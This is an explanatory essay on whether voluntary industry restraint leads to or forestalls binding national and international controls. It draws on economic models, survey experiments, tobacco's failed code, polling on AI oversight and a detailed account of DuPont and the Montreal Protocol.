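# Does industry self-restraint lead to binding international controls on technology?

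## What would it mean for self-restraint to lead to binding controls?

Companies and scientists sometimes limit a dangerous technology before any law requires them to. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical manufacturers and molecular biologists did so in the twentieth century. More recently, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have promised similar limits. Some of these efforts were followed by an international treaty and others only by national rules. Critics suspect that some helped to prevent legal controls.

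Self-restraint is a limit that firms or researchers place on their own conduct without a legal duty to do so. A binding control is a national or international rule with legal force. Self-restraint led to a binding control if, without the restraint, the rule would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all.

### From a pledge to a treaty

The simplest form of self-restraint is a pledge by a single firm, such as an AI company's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company can rewrite this policy itself. An industry code is a set of written rules that an association of firms adopts for its members. Haufler's discussion paper *Beyond Government* (1998) gives the example of chemical manufacturers whose association set rules for handling chemicals and promoted them abroad. A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of research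 or production, such as the pause that biologists called for in 1974 on some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Firms can also make promises to a government, as leading AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that officials and executives negotiated those terms without legislation or public deliberation.

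A public promise of this sort is a voluntary commitment, and no court or agency can enforce it as such. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, says that self-regulation relies on reputation, contracts and pressure from one party on another to hold companies to their word. A promise remains voluntary even when it is made with a government present or in an international setting. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes the international commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit as pledges by self-selected participants.

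Unlike self-restraint, a national law allows the state to penalise a breach. For example, the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 made some aviation certification compulsory. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer. Companies do not sign it, and it usually binds them only through the laws of the countries where they operate.

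Binding rules also vary in how tightly they bind. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, borrow a scale from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who rate an international rule by its legal obligation, its precision, and whether it gives a third party authority to interpret and implement it. A treaty may create a legal obligation in words so vague that governments keep almost complete discretion. Negotiators sometimes begin with vague terms on purpose. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes how a framework convention sets general objectives and a later protocol adds specific duties. The Montreal Protocol followed the 1985 Vienna Convention in this way. The date when a binding control arrived can therefore depend on whether one counts the convention or the protocol.

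### How a treaty reaches a firm

States negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the period between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws they need. A treaty with many parties commonly enters into force once a fixed number of states have consented, and it binds only those that have.

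A treaty that the United States has signed may still be several steps from binding a company. After the executive branch negotiates and signs it, two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the President can ratify it. Even ratification may not be enough, because many treaty provisions are "non-self-executing", which means they bind the country towards other countries but create no duty that a US court can enforce until Congress passes a law (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

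The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes this last step an explicit duty. Article VII requires each state to pass laws that criminalise certain conduct and to set up a national authority, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 166 of the 193 parties had reported implementing laws by July 2025, but only 130 of those had laws covering all the basic measures, which include penalties and controls on listed chemicals. The other 27 parties had passed nothing or had not reported, and just nine of them answered that year's request for information. States report this information themselves. Almost three decades after the treaty took effect, a firm could still operate in a member state that lacked complete laws to enforce the ban.

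National law often comes first, partly because international controls need national laws to implement them. Binding agreements also limit states' sovereignty, so states bargain over them long and hard, as Shaffer and Pollack observe. Haufler found that individual countries, rather than international organisations, had done most of the work of regulating multinational companies since the Second World War. Attempts in the 1970s and 1980s to negotiate a comprehensive agreement on corporate responsibilities at the United Nations and at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, failed or had limited success.

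A national law can also create demand for a treaty. *Domestic sources of international environmental policy* (DeSombre, 2000) examines US rules on endangered species, air pollution and fisheries. It argues that once such a rule exists, the regulated firms want foreign competitors to carry the same burden, and environmentalists want wider protection. These former opponents often join in pushing their government to threaten or impose economic restrictions on countries that resist. On this account, a good deal of what might be credited to persuasion is due to power. Anyone claiming that a promise led to a treaty must therefore often show both that the promise helped to bring about a national law and that the law helped to bring about the treaty.

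### What restraint can do to law

Self-restraint could give legislators a tested model. Firms or laboratories learn by practice what a safeguard costs and whether it works, and a government then writes the practice into law, a step known as codification. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 policy paper, forecast that voluntary schemes might build the infrastructure that formal rules would need, but that self-regulation alone would probably not suffice. Similarly, some international lawyers treat "soft law", their term for instruments that lack full legal force, as a step toward binding law. Shaffer and Pollack accept that this happens, chiefly where powerful states agree on what they want. Where those states disagree, Shaffer and Pollack expect governments to use soft law against binding rules they dislike. Their argument mostly concerns agreements between states, so it applies to companies'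 promises only by analogy.

Restraint can also lead firms to want their rivals bound. A company that limits itself takes on a burden. A competitor that has promised nothing avoids that burden but still benefits from the industry's better reputation. A law would end this free riding. It is uncertain how far a voluntary promise leads firms to want such a law. The firms in DeSombre's argument have legal duties they cannot escape, whereas a firm tired of its own promise can drop it more easily than it can lobby for a treaty. An industry can also want law without a record of restraint. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), aviation leaders championed the 1926 Act because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

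Outsiders also learn something about how serious insiders think a danger is when a manufacturer gives up sales or scientists stop their own experiments. The restraint is more informative when it requires a larger sacrifice, since anyone can make a promise that requires none. But the same act can persuade people that the danger is under control. Firms may hope for this. In a Stanford GSB article (2019), a researcher who studies this strategy describes companies signalling that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

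Forestalling is voluntary action that prevents, delays or weakens a law that would otherwise have passed. Haufler lists avoiding government regulation among the ordinary motives for self-regulation, along with efficiency and reputation. Experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) suggest that modest voluntary programmes can reduce demand for strict laws.

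Finally, restraint may make no difference. Haufler reports the view, alongside more hopeful ones, that some commitments only describe what the leading companies already do. A company can keep such a commitment without changing anything. The same problem arises with treaties. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states generally comply with international regulatory agreements but question the lessons that others draw from this. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, distinguishes compliance, which means that behaviour matches a rule, from effectiveness, which requires that the rule caused the behaviour.

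Several of these effects can occur in one case. An industry code might delay a national law for ten years and then supply half its wording. Whether the code helped or hindered depends on what the law would have said if it had passed ten years earlier.

### Why the order of events proves little

Suppose an industry promises to limit a product and governments sign a treaty on it a few years later. The promise may have made the treaty easier to reach, but it is just as possible that companies made the promise because they expected a law.

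Firms follow what legislators are doing. A company that expects regulation may promise restraint early, hoping to soften the rule or get a head start on compliance. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997) models how a threat of legislation induces polluters to join a voluntary agreement. If that threat later becomes law, it has produced both the agreement and the law, and the law might have arrived on the same date without the agreement.

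A disaster can play the same role. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and the thalidomide tragedy of 1957–1961 led it to require evidence that drugs work. Aviation standards rose sharply after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites these cases to show that rigorous outside oversight has often come only after a serious incident. Such an incident also frightens companies, so their promises and new bills may follow it within months of each other. New scientific evidence of harm can also prompt both.

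Relying on the cases people remember creates a second problem, because studying only cases that reached the outcome of interest biases the conclusions. Geddes showed this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. She tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and got a different answer each time.

An example with invented numbers shows how looking only at famous cases can mislead. In this example, industry makes promises about 40 of 80 hazardous technologies. Treaties follow for four of those 40 and for four of the other 40. The promises have made no difference, since the rate is one in ten either way. But a writer who recalls only the four famous cases in which a treaty followed a promise will conclude that promises always succeed, because he overlooks the 36 promises that no treaty followed and the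 four treaties that came about without a promise.

Forestalling is especially easy to miss because no public event marks the absence of a law. A fair sample is hard to draw in any case, partly because, as Haufler noted in 1998, there was no central register of voluntary agreements and corporate codes. Critics can overstate the problem of selection, however. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, holds that even scholars who do not aim to generalise need to take the problem seriously, but that some disputes about it are really misunderstandings about which outcome is at issue and which cases make a proper comparison. A small set of cases can still provide some evidence of how restraint affects law if it includes failures and the outcome is clear, but it cannot yield a reliable rate of success.

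### Five questions for each case

Five questions help to separate what came first from what caused what.

1. Who promised what, and what share of the industry did they cover? A vague promise gives legislators little to copy. Partial coverage leaves free riders, whose rivals may then ask for law, while full coverage may persuade the public that no law is necessary.

2. What legal threat existed then? A pending bill, a lawsuit or a regulator's published proposal makes it more likely that the threat produced both the promise and the later rule. A costly promise made when no government was considering action is better evidence that the restraint had a force of its own.

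3. What binding rule followed, and was it national or international? It matters here whether the rule took effect, whether it reached firms through national law, and whether it demanded more than they had already promised.

4. What text, method or people carried over? Shared wording, the same procedure for verification (checking, by inspection or measurement, that a party does what it promised), or the same experts at the drafting table are traces that researchers can follow. They are good evidence that restraint shaped the content of a law, and much weaker evidence that the law depended on it.

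5. What would probably have happened otherwise? Nobody can observe this directly. The best substitutes are countries where the industry promised nothing, similar hazards that drew no promise, and records from the time that show what officials intended to do before the companies spoke up. Where all of these are missing, the honest answer may be that the cause is unknown, however neat the sequence looks.

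## Do voluntary promises reduce the demand for law?

A law usually needs people who want it enough to work for it. Campaign groups have to raise money, voters have to press their legislators, and officials have to find time for drafting. A voluntary measure can weaken that effort without changing anyone's view of the danger, because it leaves less for a law to achieve. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) used this idea to build an economic model of how self-regulation can forestall law.

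### The price of a campaign

In the model, firms in a polluting industry first choose how far to cut their pollution voluntarily. The public sees the cuts and decides whether campaigning for a law is worth the effort of learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. If people campaign, they and the firms each try to influence how strict the law will be. The firms then compete to sell their goods, with whatever costs the voluntary cuts or the law have added.

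Firms make that opening choice with a possible campaign for a law in mind. They can estimate how much the public would gain from the law, and therefore the smallest voluntary cut that would make campaigning not worth the effort.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 10 to the public after allowing for higher prices, and a campaign to get it costs 3. If the firms do nothing, people campaign and gain 7 overall. If the firms make cuts worth 7, a law would add only 3, which is what the campaign would cost, so people have no reason to start one. Cuts worth 6 would not prevent a campaign, since people would spend 3 to gain 4. If the campaign costs 6, cuts worth 4 are enough to prevent the law, and if it costs more than 10, the firms need not do anything.

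The restraint an industry offers therefore depends on how easily its opponents can organise, as well as on how much harm it does. Two equally harmful industries might make very different promises because one faces a well-funded movement and the other a scattered public.

The voluntary cuts must also cost the firms less than the law would. If the law would cost the industry 12, and cuts worth 7 to the public would cost the industry 5, the firms save 7 by acting first. Maxwell and colleagues compare this with the way an established company keeps a competitor out of its market. The company normally makes entry less rewarding, whereas these firms make it more comfortable for the public to stay out of politics.

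Free riding could undo the plan, because every firm escapes the law whether or not it helped to prevent it. The threshold reduces that temptation. Suppose ten equal firms each make cuts worth 0.7, at a cost of 0.5 each. If one drops out, the total falls to 6.3, below the threshold, and people start campaigning. The resulting law costs the firm that left 1.2, so it would have done better to stay, and no one has to enforce the arrangement. But a firm that expects the other nine to do nothing will also do nothing, since its own 0.7 would be wasted. The threshold also gives less protection against free riding in an industry of several hundred small firms, where each can assume that nobody will notice if it drops out. A trade association can help by making participation a condition of membership, as American chemical manufacturers did with their Responsible Care code.

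### Whether the public loses

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also identify conditions under which forestalling a law makes some people better off and nobody worse off. In the example, the public ends up with 7 either way, from voluntary cuts worth 7 or from a law worth 10 minus a campaign that costs 3. With the voluntary cuts, the firms save money and neither side spends anything on a political fight.

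This conclusion depends on several assumptions, above all that the firms cannot reverse their voluntary cuts. That is reasonable for a factory that has replaced its old equipment with a cleaner process, but much less so for a published policy. Suppose the firms promise cuts worth 7, the campaigners stop campaigning, and restarting later would cost 6 because members have left. The firms can then reduce their cuts to 4 without provoking a new campaign, which leaves the public 3 worse off than if it had campaigned at the start.

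People who foresee this will discount the promise. If they think it has only an even chance of being kept, and that they will get no second chance to campaign, they will value a promise worth 7 if kept at only 3.5. To forestall a law when a campaign costs 3, the firms would have to promise something worth 14, which is more than the law itself is worth. When a campaign costs 6, a promise worth 8 is enough, even with the same doubts. A promise that people doubt can therefore still forestall a law if the public finds it hard enough to organise.

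The public must also be able to judge what the cuts are worth. If it mistakes cuts worth 2 for cuts worth 7, it gives up a law and gets little in return. The comparison also assumes that a law requires a costly campaign. If legislators were about to pass the law anyway and the firms' announcement persuaded them to drop it, the public would get 7 instead of 10.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States between 1988 and 1992. They measured the threat of regulation by membership of conservation groups, and found that a greater threat led firms to reduce their releases. This fits the model, because people who are already organised can campaign more easily, so firms must offer them more. But strong conservation groups may also embarrass a local plant or take it to court, which could reduce pollution without any prospect of a new law.

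Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, in the middle of the period. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) cites earlier research that found firms going beyond existing standards before that change. The researchers could not tell whether the firms hoped to influence the new rules or were just preparing for them. The test on toxic releases is also limited because it measures only pollution. It supports the claim that a threat of law produces restraint but does not show that the restraint stopped any law.

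### Delay

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how firms, a regulator and activists who can organise boycotts choose when to act. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. This may be because an official who thinks a firm could soon solve the problem has a reason to wait, as does a firm that doubts the official will ever act.

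Delay does serious damage when harm accumulates. If a law would provide 10 units of public benefit a year and a voluntary stopgap provides 4, the public loses 18 units when the law arrives three years late, even if it is exactly the law people originally wanted.

Egorov and Harstad also find that which side benefits from self-restraint depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the activists' ability to apply this pressure helps the activists and hurts the firms. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to forestall regulation, which helps the firms and hurts the activists. A campaigner might therefore reasonably welcome a pledge in a country where no law is in prospect but oppose the same pledge where a bill is close to passing.

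### Firms that want the law

The firms discussed so far all preferred to avoid regulation, but in Denicolò's model one firm wants it. The government would pass a stricter rule if it knew that compliance was cheap, but it suspects that compliance is expensive. The firms know the true cost, and one of them, the leader, can comply more cheaply than its rival.

The leader can show more convincingly that compliance is cheap by adopting the clean technology before any rule requires it, since doing so would lose the leader money if the technology were expensive. The government has no reason to believe a mere announcement, because the leader would gain from the rule even if compliance were expensive, as its rival would suffer more.

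One of Denicolò's numerical examples shows when the signal works. Profits are scaled so that each firm earns 100 while both use the dirty technology. If the clean technology is expensive, a leader that adopts it alone earns about 56, or 44 less. If the government then makes both firms use it, the leader's profit rises to about 127 and the rival's falls to 14. The leader now earns 27 more than it did when both firms used the dirty technology, so it recovers the 44 only if the period after the rule counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before. If the clean technology is cheap, the leader gives up nothing by adopting it early, and the rule raises its profit to about 156.

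If the future counts for less than 1.65 times the present, only a leader with cheap technology moves early, so the government can safely infer that the rule is affordable. If the future counts for more, a leader with expensive technology may also move early, and the government may then adopt a rule that does more harm than good.

Denicolò's second example involves a company that has a market to itself and a newcomer that must pay a fixed cost to enter it. A strict rule can make entry unprofitable. With one set of his figures, the established company earns about 27% more as a regulated monopolist than as one of two unregulated competitors, even though the rule raises its own costs. When a leading firm restrains itself and calls for law, it is therefore hard to tell how much it is motivated by concern about the danger and how much by the prospect of fewer rivals.

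Denicolò calls the conditions for his result restrictive. The leader has to profit from the rule, and the government has to be pessimistic enough that it would not act without the signal. He offers the theory as a complement to forestalling and to the explanation that customers reward firms for clean products. Customer rewards poorly explain restraint that customers never see, such as a change to a production process or to an ingredient sold to other manufacturers.

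How a firm responds to a proposed rule helps tell these motives apart. A firm that hoped to forestall the rule would prefer not to have it, while a firm that was signalling should welcome it and may even lobby for it. Denicolò points to California's gasoline rules of 1992. The oil industry's association strongly opposed them because they would raise refining costs, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them.

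### How voters and legislators respond

These models assume that people compare a voluntary measure with a law and adjust their demands. Several researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of what companies are doing, then asking whether they would support legislation. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers is probably due to what people read.

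Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments of this kind on voters, activists and government officials. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, report that the experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. Voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules in all three groups. The drop was large when nearly all the firms in an industry joined and small when only half did.

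The difference fits the idea of a threshold. If a programme worth 7 loses half its members, it may be worth only 3.5, and a campaign that costs 3 becomes attractive again. People might also distrust a programme that half the industry has refused to join. Either way, a few firms that refuse to join could do more than campaigners can to keep a law possible.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was preparing for a referendum on how Swiss firms behave in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. This is stronger evidence than most surveys provide, because the respondents faced a real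 vote on the same question. It also suggests that people discount promises they doubt, as in the example of the half-believed promise.

Dana and Nadler found an effect in the opposite direction. Their two studies suggest that support for legislation can rise after companies announce that they are adopting politically disputed practices, such as selling cage-free eggs, though the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They had predicted that support might either fall because companies seem to be dealing with the problem or rise because the announcement alerts people to a problem that needs a law.

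The effect of an announcement may depend on how much people have already thought about the issue, which would reconcile this result with the other experiments. Many people have never considered whether the law should say anything about hens' cages. When a large company changes its practice, they learn that the issue exists and that a solution is practicable. This resembles Denicolò's signal, with voters receiving it instead of the government. When a programme covers a whole industry and people already care about the issue, they learn less from it and are more likely to be reassured. No experiment described here compares the two situations directly, so this explanation remains a guess.

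Political orientation also matters among the people who write laws. For *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2018) invited state legislators in 48 US states to take a survey in the summer of 2016. They wrote to 7,338 addresses and 663 people responded, about three-quarters legislators and the rest staff. Roughly 109 of them left before answering any of the main questions.

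Each participant read an imaginary e-mail from a constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In one version, the constituent belonged to a campaign that urged people to contact their representatives. In another, the campaign urged a boycott of businesses that paid less, and the constituent planned to join it but also asked the legislator for help. A control version referred only vaguely to a group. The table gives the estimated probability of each response to the two campaign e-mails.

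| Response | Lobbying e-mail | Boycott e-mail |
|---|---|---|
| Expects voters to give the legislature substantial credit for a wage rise | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Expects voters to give interest groups substantial credit | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Somewhat or very likely to answer the e-mail | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Somewhat or very likely to sponsor a bill, all participants | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Somewhat or very likely to sponsor a bill, Republicans | 0.05 | 0.01 |
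| Somewhat or very likely to sponsor a bill, Democrats | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Among all participants, the gap in willingness to sponsor a bill could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and even the boycott e-mail made sponsorship more likely than the control did. The parties responded differently, however. The probability that a Republican was "very unlikely" to sponsor a bill was 0.80 after the boycott e-mail and 0.52 after the lobbying e-mail. Democrats became somewhat more willing to act when they read about the boycott.

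Druckman and Valdes expected legislators to lose interest because they would get less credit for the result. They found almost no correlation between expected credit and willingness to act, and think it more likely that some legislators trust the market to deal with the issue. If so, a company's pledge might also make those legislators less willing to act. The experiment does not establish this, because the e-mails described pressure on companies, not promises by them. It also concerned the minimum wage, an issue on which the parties already strongly disagreed.

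### Tobacco's alternative to a treaty

Tobacco companies once tried to forestall an international treaty with a voluntary code. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes how British American Tobacco, Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International worked on a global code between 1999 and 2001 as an alternative to the World Health Organization's (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. They intended an independent body to audit it, but the marketing standards they announced in September 2001 included no auditor. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, noted that the companies had launched the standards while governments were negotiating the treaty, and dismissed them as public relations. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, a 2012 study of the industry's strategy, found that companies also questioned the WHO's mandate and warned of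 economic damage. Governments adopted the treaty in 2003, and 180 of the 193 members of the United Nations had ratified it by 2016, as Ulucanlar and colleagues report in *The Policy Dystopia Model*. The lack of an auditor gave people little reason to believe in the code. The timing was probably just as damaging, because campaigners and governments had already done much of the organising. In the earlier example, once people have spent their 3 on a campaign, only a voluntary measure worth the full 10 would give them a reason to stop.

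### Opinion on AI oversight

Americans say they want binding rules for AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters under 35 were less decided, with 50% choosing required review.

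The institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, wrote the questions and recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Its margin of error of 4.2 percentage points does not cover any effect of the wording. Support for federal oversight varied with the wording, from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question. Still, the 43-point lead for required review is too large for sampling error to explain.

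However, the institute varied only how it asked about oversight. It did not compare voters who had just read about AI companies' promises with voters who had not, so its poll does not test whether such promises reduce demand for law. Even strong initial support can fall. About 60% of the Swiss respondents favoured state intervention, but credible company initiatives reduced that share substantially.

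A proper test would tell some voters, chosen at random, that nearly all leading AI companies had agreed to outside review, tell others that only half had, and tell a control group nothing. It would also vary whether voters were told that someone independent checked the companies' compliance. Voters' answers might have changed since June, because leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026.

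## Did the CFC makers' restraint bring about the Montreal Protocol?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that were popular because they neither burn nor poison people. They were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. But they destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required member countries to cut their use of CFCs, and later revisions set dates for ending that use.

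Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* notes that people often cite the Montreal Protocol as one of the clearest examples of business influence on an environmental agreement. DuPont, the American company that led the CFC market, supported the treaty but did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had agreed on it. In 1975 DuPont had made a conditional promise to stop, and it had kept producing them since.

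### DuPont's position from 1974 to 1987

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont officials pledged in 1975 to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Meanwhile, the company urged Congress and federal agencies to wait two or three years for better evidence, and the chemical industry put $3–5 million into academic research on the question. A DuPont spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. The pledge cost DuPont nothing at the time,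 and it may have been an attempt to forestall regulation, since it gave legislators a reason to wait.

Some of DuPont's customers acted before DuPont did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of consumer products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other big companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. No federal rule required them to switch, so this was self-restraint, though the threat of regulation was growing. Also in 1975, Oregon banned CFC aerosols, legislators introduced bills in a dozen states, and a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger to the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978.

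In 1980, after an Academy report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16% of the ozone layer, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate other uses as well. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The pressure soon eased anyway, because new Academy reports lowered the predicted loss to 2–4% and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes.

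Governments kept negotiating and in March 1985 adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them in general terms to protect the ozone layer. That spring British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or natural processes had caused it. But the hole alarmed the public, and by 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

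In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their conclusion that production should stay at its existing level.

DuPont published its new position in September 1986, shortly after the Alliance announced a similar one. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, but that scientists could not identify a safe rate of growth. He therefore supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention that would limit emissions worldwide. He added that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if companies had the incentive to develop them.

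DuPont was asking for legal limits and did not offer to cut its own production in the meantime. A worldwide freeze would have let it sell as much as before. A year later, on September 16, 1987, governments adopted a treaty that went further than a freeze.

### The treaty's cuts and its trade measures

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) covers five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals that contain bromine. It limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From July 1989, consumption of the five CFCs could not exceed its 1986 level. The limit fell to 80% of that level in July 1993 and was due to fall to 50% in July 1998. For halons, the protocol required only a freeze, starting in 1992.

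The limit applied to a weighted total of the five CFCs, so countries could choose which ones to cut. Each chemical's weight reflected how much ozone it destroys. CFC-11 had a weight of 1 and CFC-113, a solvent, had a weight of 0.8, so ten tonnes of CFC-113 counted as eight tonnes of CFC-11. Similar limits applied to production, with an extra 10–15% of the 1986 level allowed for supplying developing countries and for moving production between members to save money. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their cuts by ten years.

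A country that stayed outside the treaty could have kept making cheap CFCs and taken customers from those that joined. The trade measures in Article 4 made this free riding less attractive:

- Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect.
- They also had to draw up a list of products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and those that did not object to the list had to ban imports of these from non-members.
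- They had to consider whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113.
- They could not give new subsidies or loans for exporting CFC production equipment to non-members.

The definition of consumption also discouraged exports to non-members. Suppose a member made 100 tonnes and exported 30 of them to a non-member. Before 1993, its consumption counted as 70 tonnes. From 1993, it could no longer subtract those exports, so all 100 tonnes counted toward its limit. However, a non-member could escape the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was keeping within the treaty's limits.

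The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986 had ratified it, so a few small, enthusiastic countries could not bring it into force without the large users. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain, West Germany and the European Community followed on December 16, and France on December 28, four days before the treaty took effect.

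The text also made it fairly easy to tighten the controls later. If members could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of all members' total consumption could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list. The decision would bind every member, including those that had voted against it, without another round of ratification.

### Why a producer came to want a treaty

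CFCs had become a poor business by the mid-1980s. Once American customers stopped buying CFC aerosols, US factories could make far more CFCs than they could sell. Prices after inflation stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its largest customers heavy discounts. European governments had refused to match the American ban, so producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept their aerosol customers. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that the ban cost US manufacturers 20% of the world market.

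CFC makers could earn higher profits from substitutes, but only if a law removed the competition from CFCs. DuPont's chemists had identified several possible replacements by the late 1970s. The company expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs, and no customer would pay that while those CFCs were available.

An example with invented numbers shows how a ban could raise a CFC maker's earnings. A company sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne and earns $50 on each tonne, or $5,000 in total. Its substitute costs $6,000 a tonne to make and sells for $7,000. While the CFC is legal, the company sells none of the substitute. After a worldwide ban, suppose 60% of the demand disappears because customers find ways to avoid both chemicals. The company still sells 40 tonnes of the substitute and earns $40,000, before paying for its new factory.

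Customers had limited reason to oppose higher CFC prices, because the chemicals made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner. They worried more about equipment they already owned, which might become useless if supplies ended too soon.

Few rivals could share in the new market for CFC substitutes, because making them required difficult chemistry and plants that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Falkner reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s and revived the programme in 1986, before the treaty. It spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, more than any competitor.

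DuPont also faced the prospect of a strict American law, which Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, thought was inevitable unless the industry acted. Such a law might have repeated the aerosol episode, when demand collapsed before DuPont could sell a replacement, while European companies kept their markets. DuPont needed a rule strict enough to make customers switch, slow enough to let the company build new plants, and binding on its foreign competitors. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the treaty depended on American negotiators ensuring that European producers gained no advantage.

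Limiting supply can also make the remaining CFCs more profitable, because customers bid up the price. In August 1988, the Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages. Congress later took some of this money through a windfall profits tax.

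DeSombre's argument that domestic rules lead companies to seek the same rules for foreign rivals therefore fits this case well. Denicolò's model, in which a leading firm welcomes a rule that costs its competitors more, also fits, except that DuPont had not adopted the cleaner product first.

### Profit, science or diplomacy

Low profits on CFCs and the prospect of selling more expensive substitutes cannot by themselves explain why DuPont changed its mind. CFC profits had been low since the late 1970s, and the company already knew about the substitutes in 1980. If these reasons had been enough, it would have asked for a treaty then. Instead it organised a lobby against regulation and later cut its research. CFCs also brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987, so neither keeping nor replacing them would have transformed the company.

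In 1980 DuPont could still hope to avoid further regulation, but by 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, it expected a strict American law if there was no treaty. A treaty could therefore be worse for DuPont than no regulation and still be much better than regulation in the United States alone. This helps to reconcile Maxwell and Briscoe, who describe international regulation as an opportunity for large producers, with Falkner, who calls it a second-best outcome for companies that had fought controls for over ten years.

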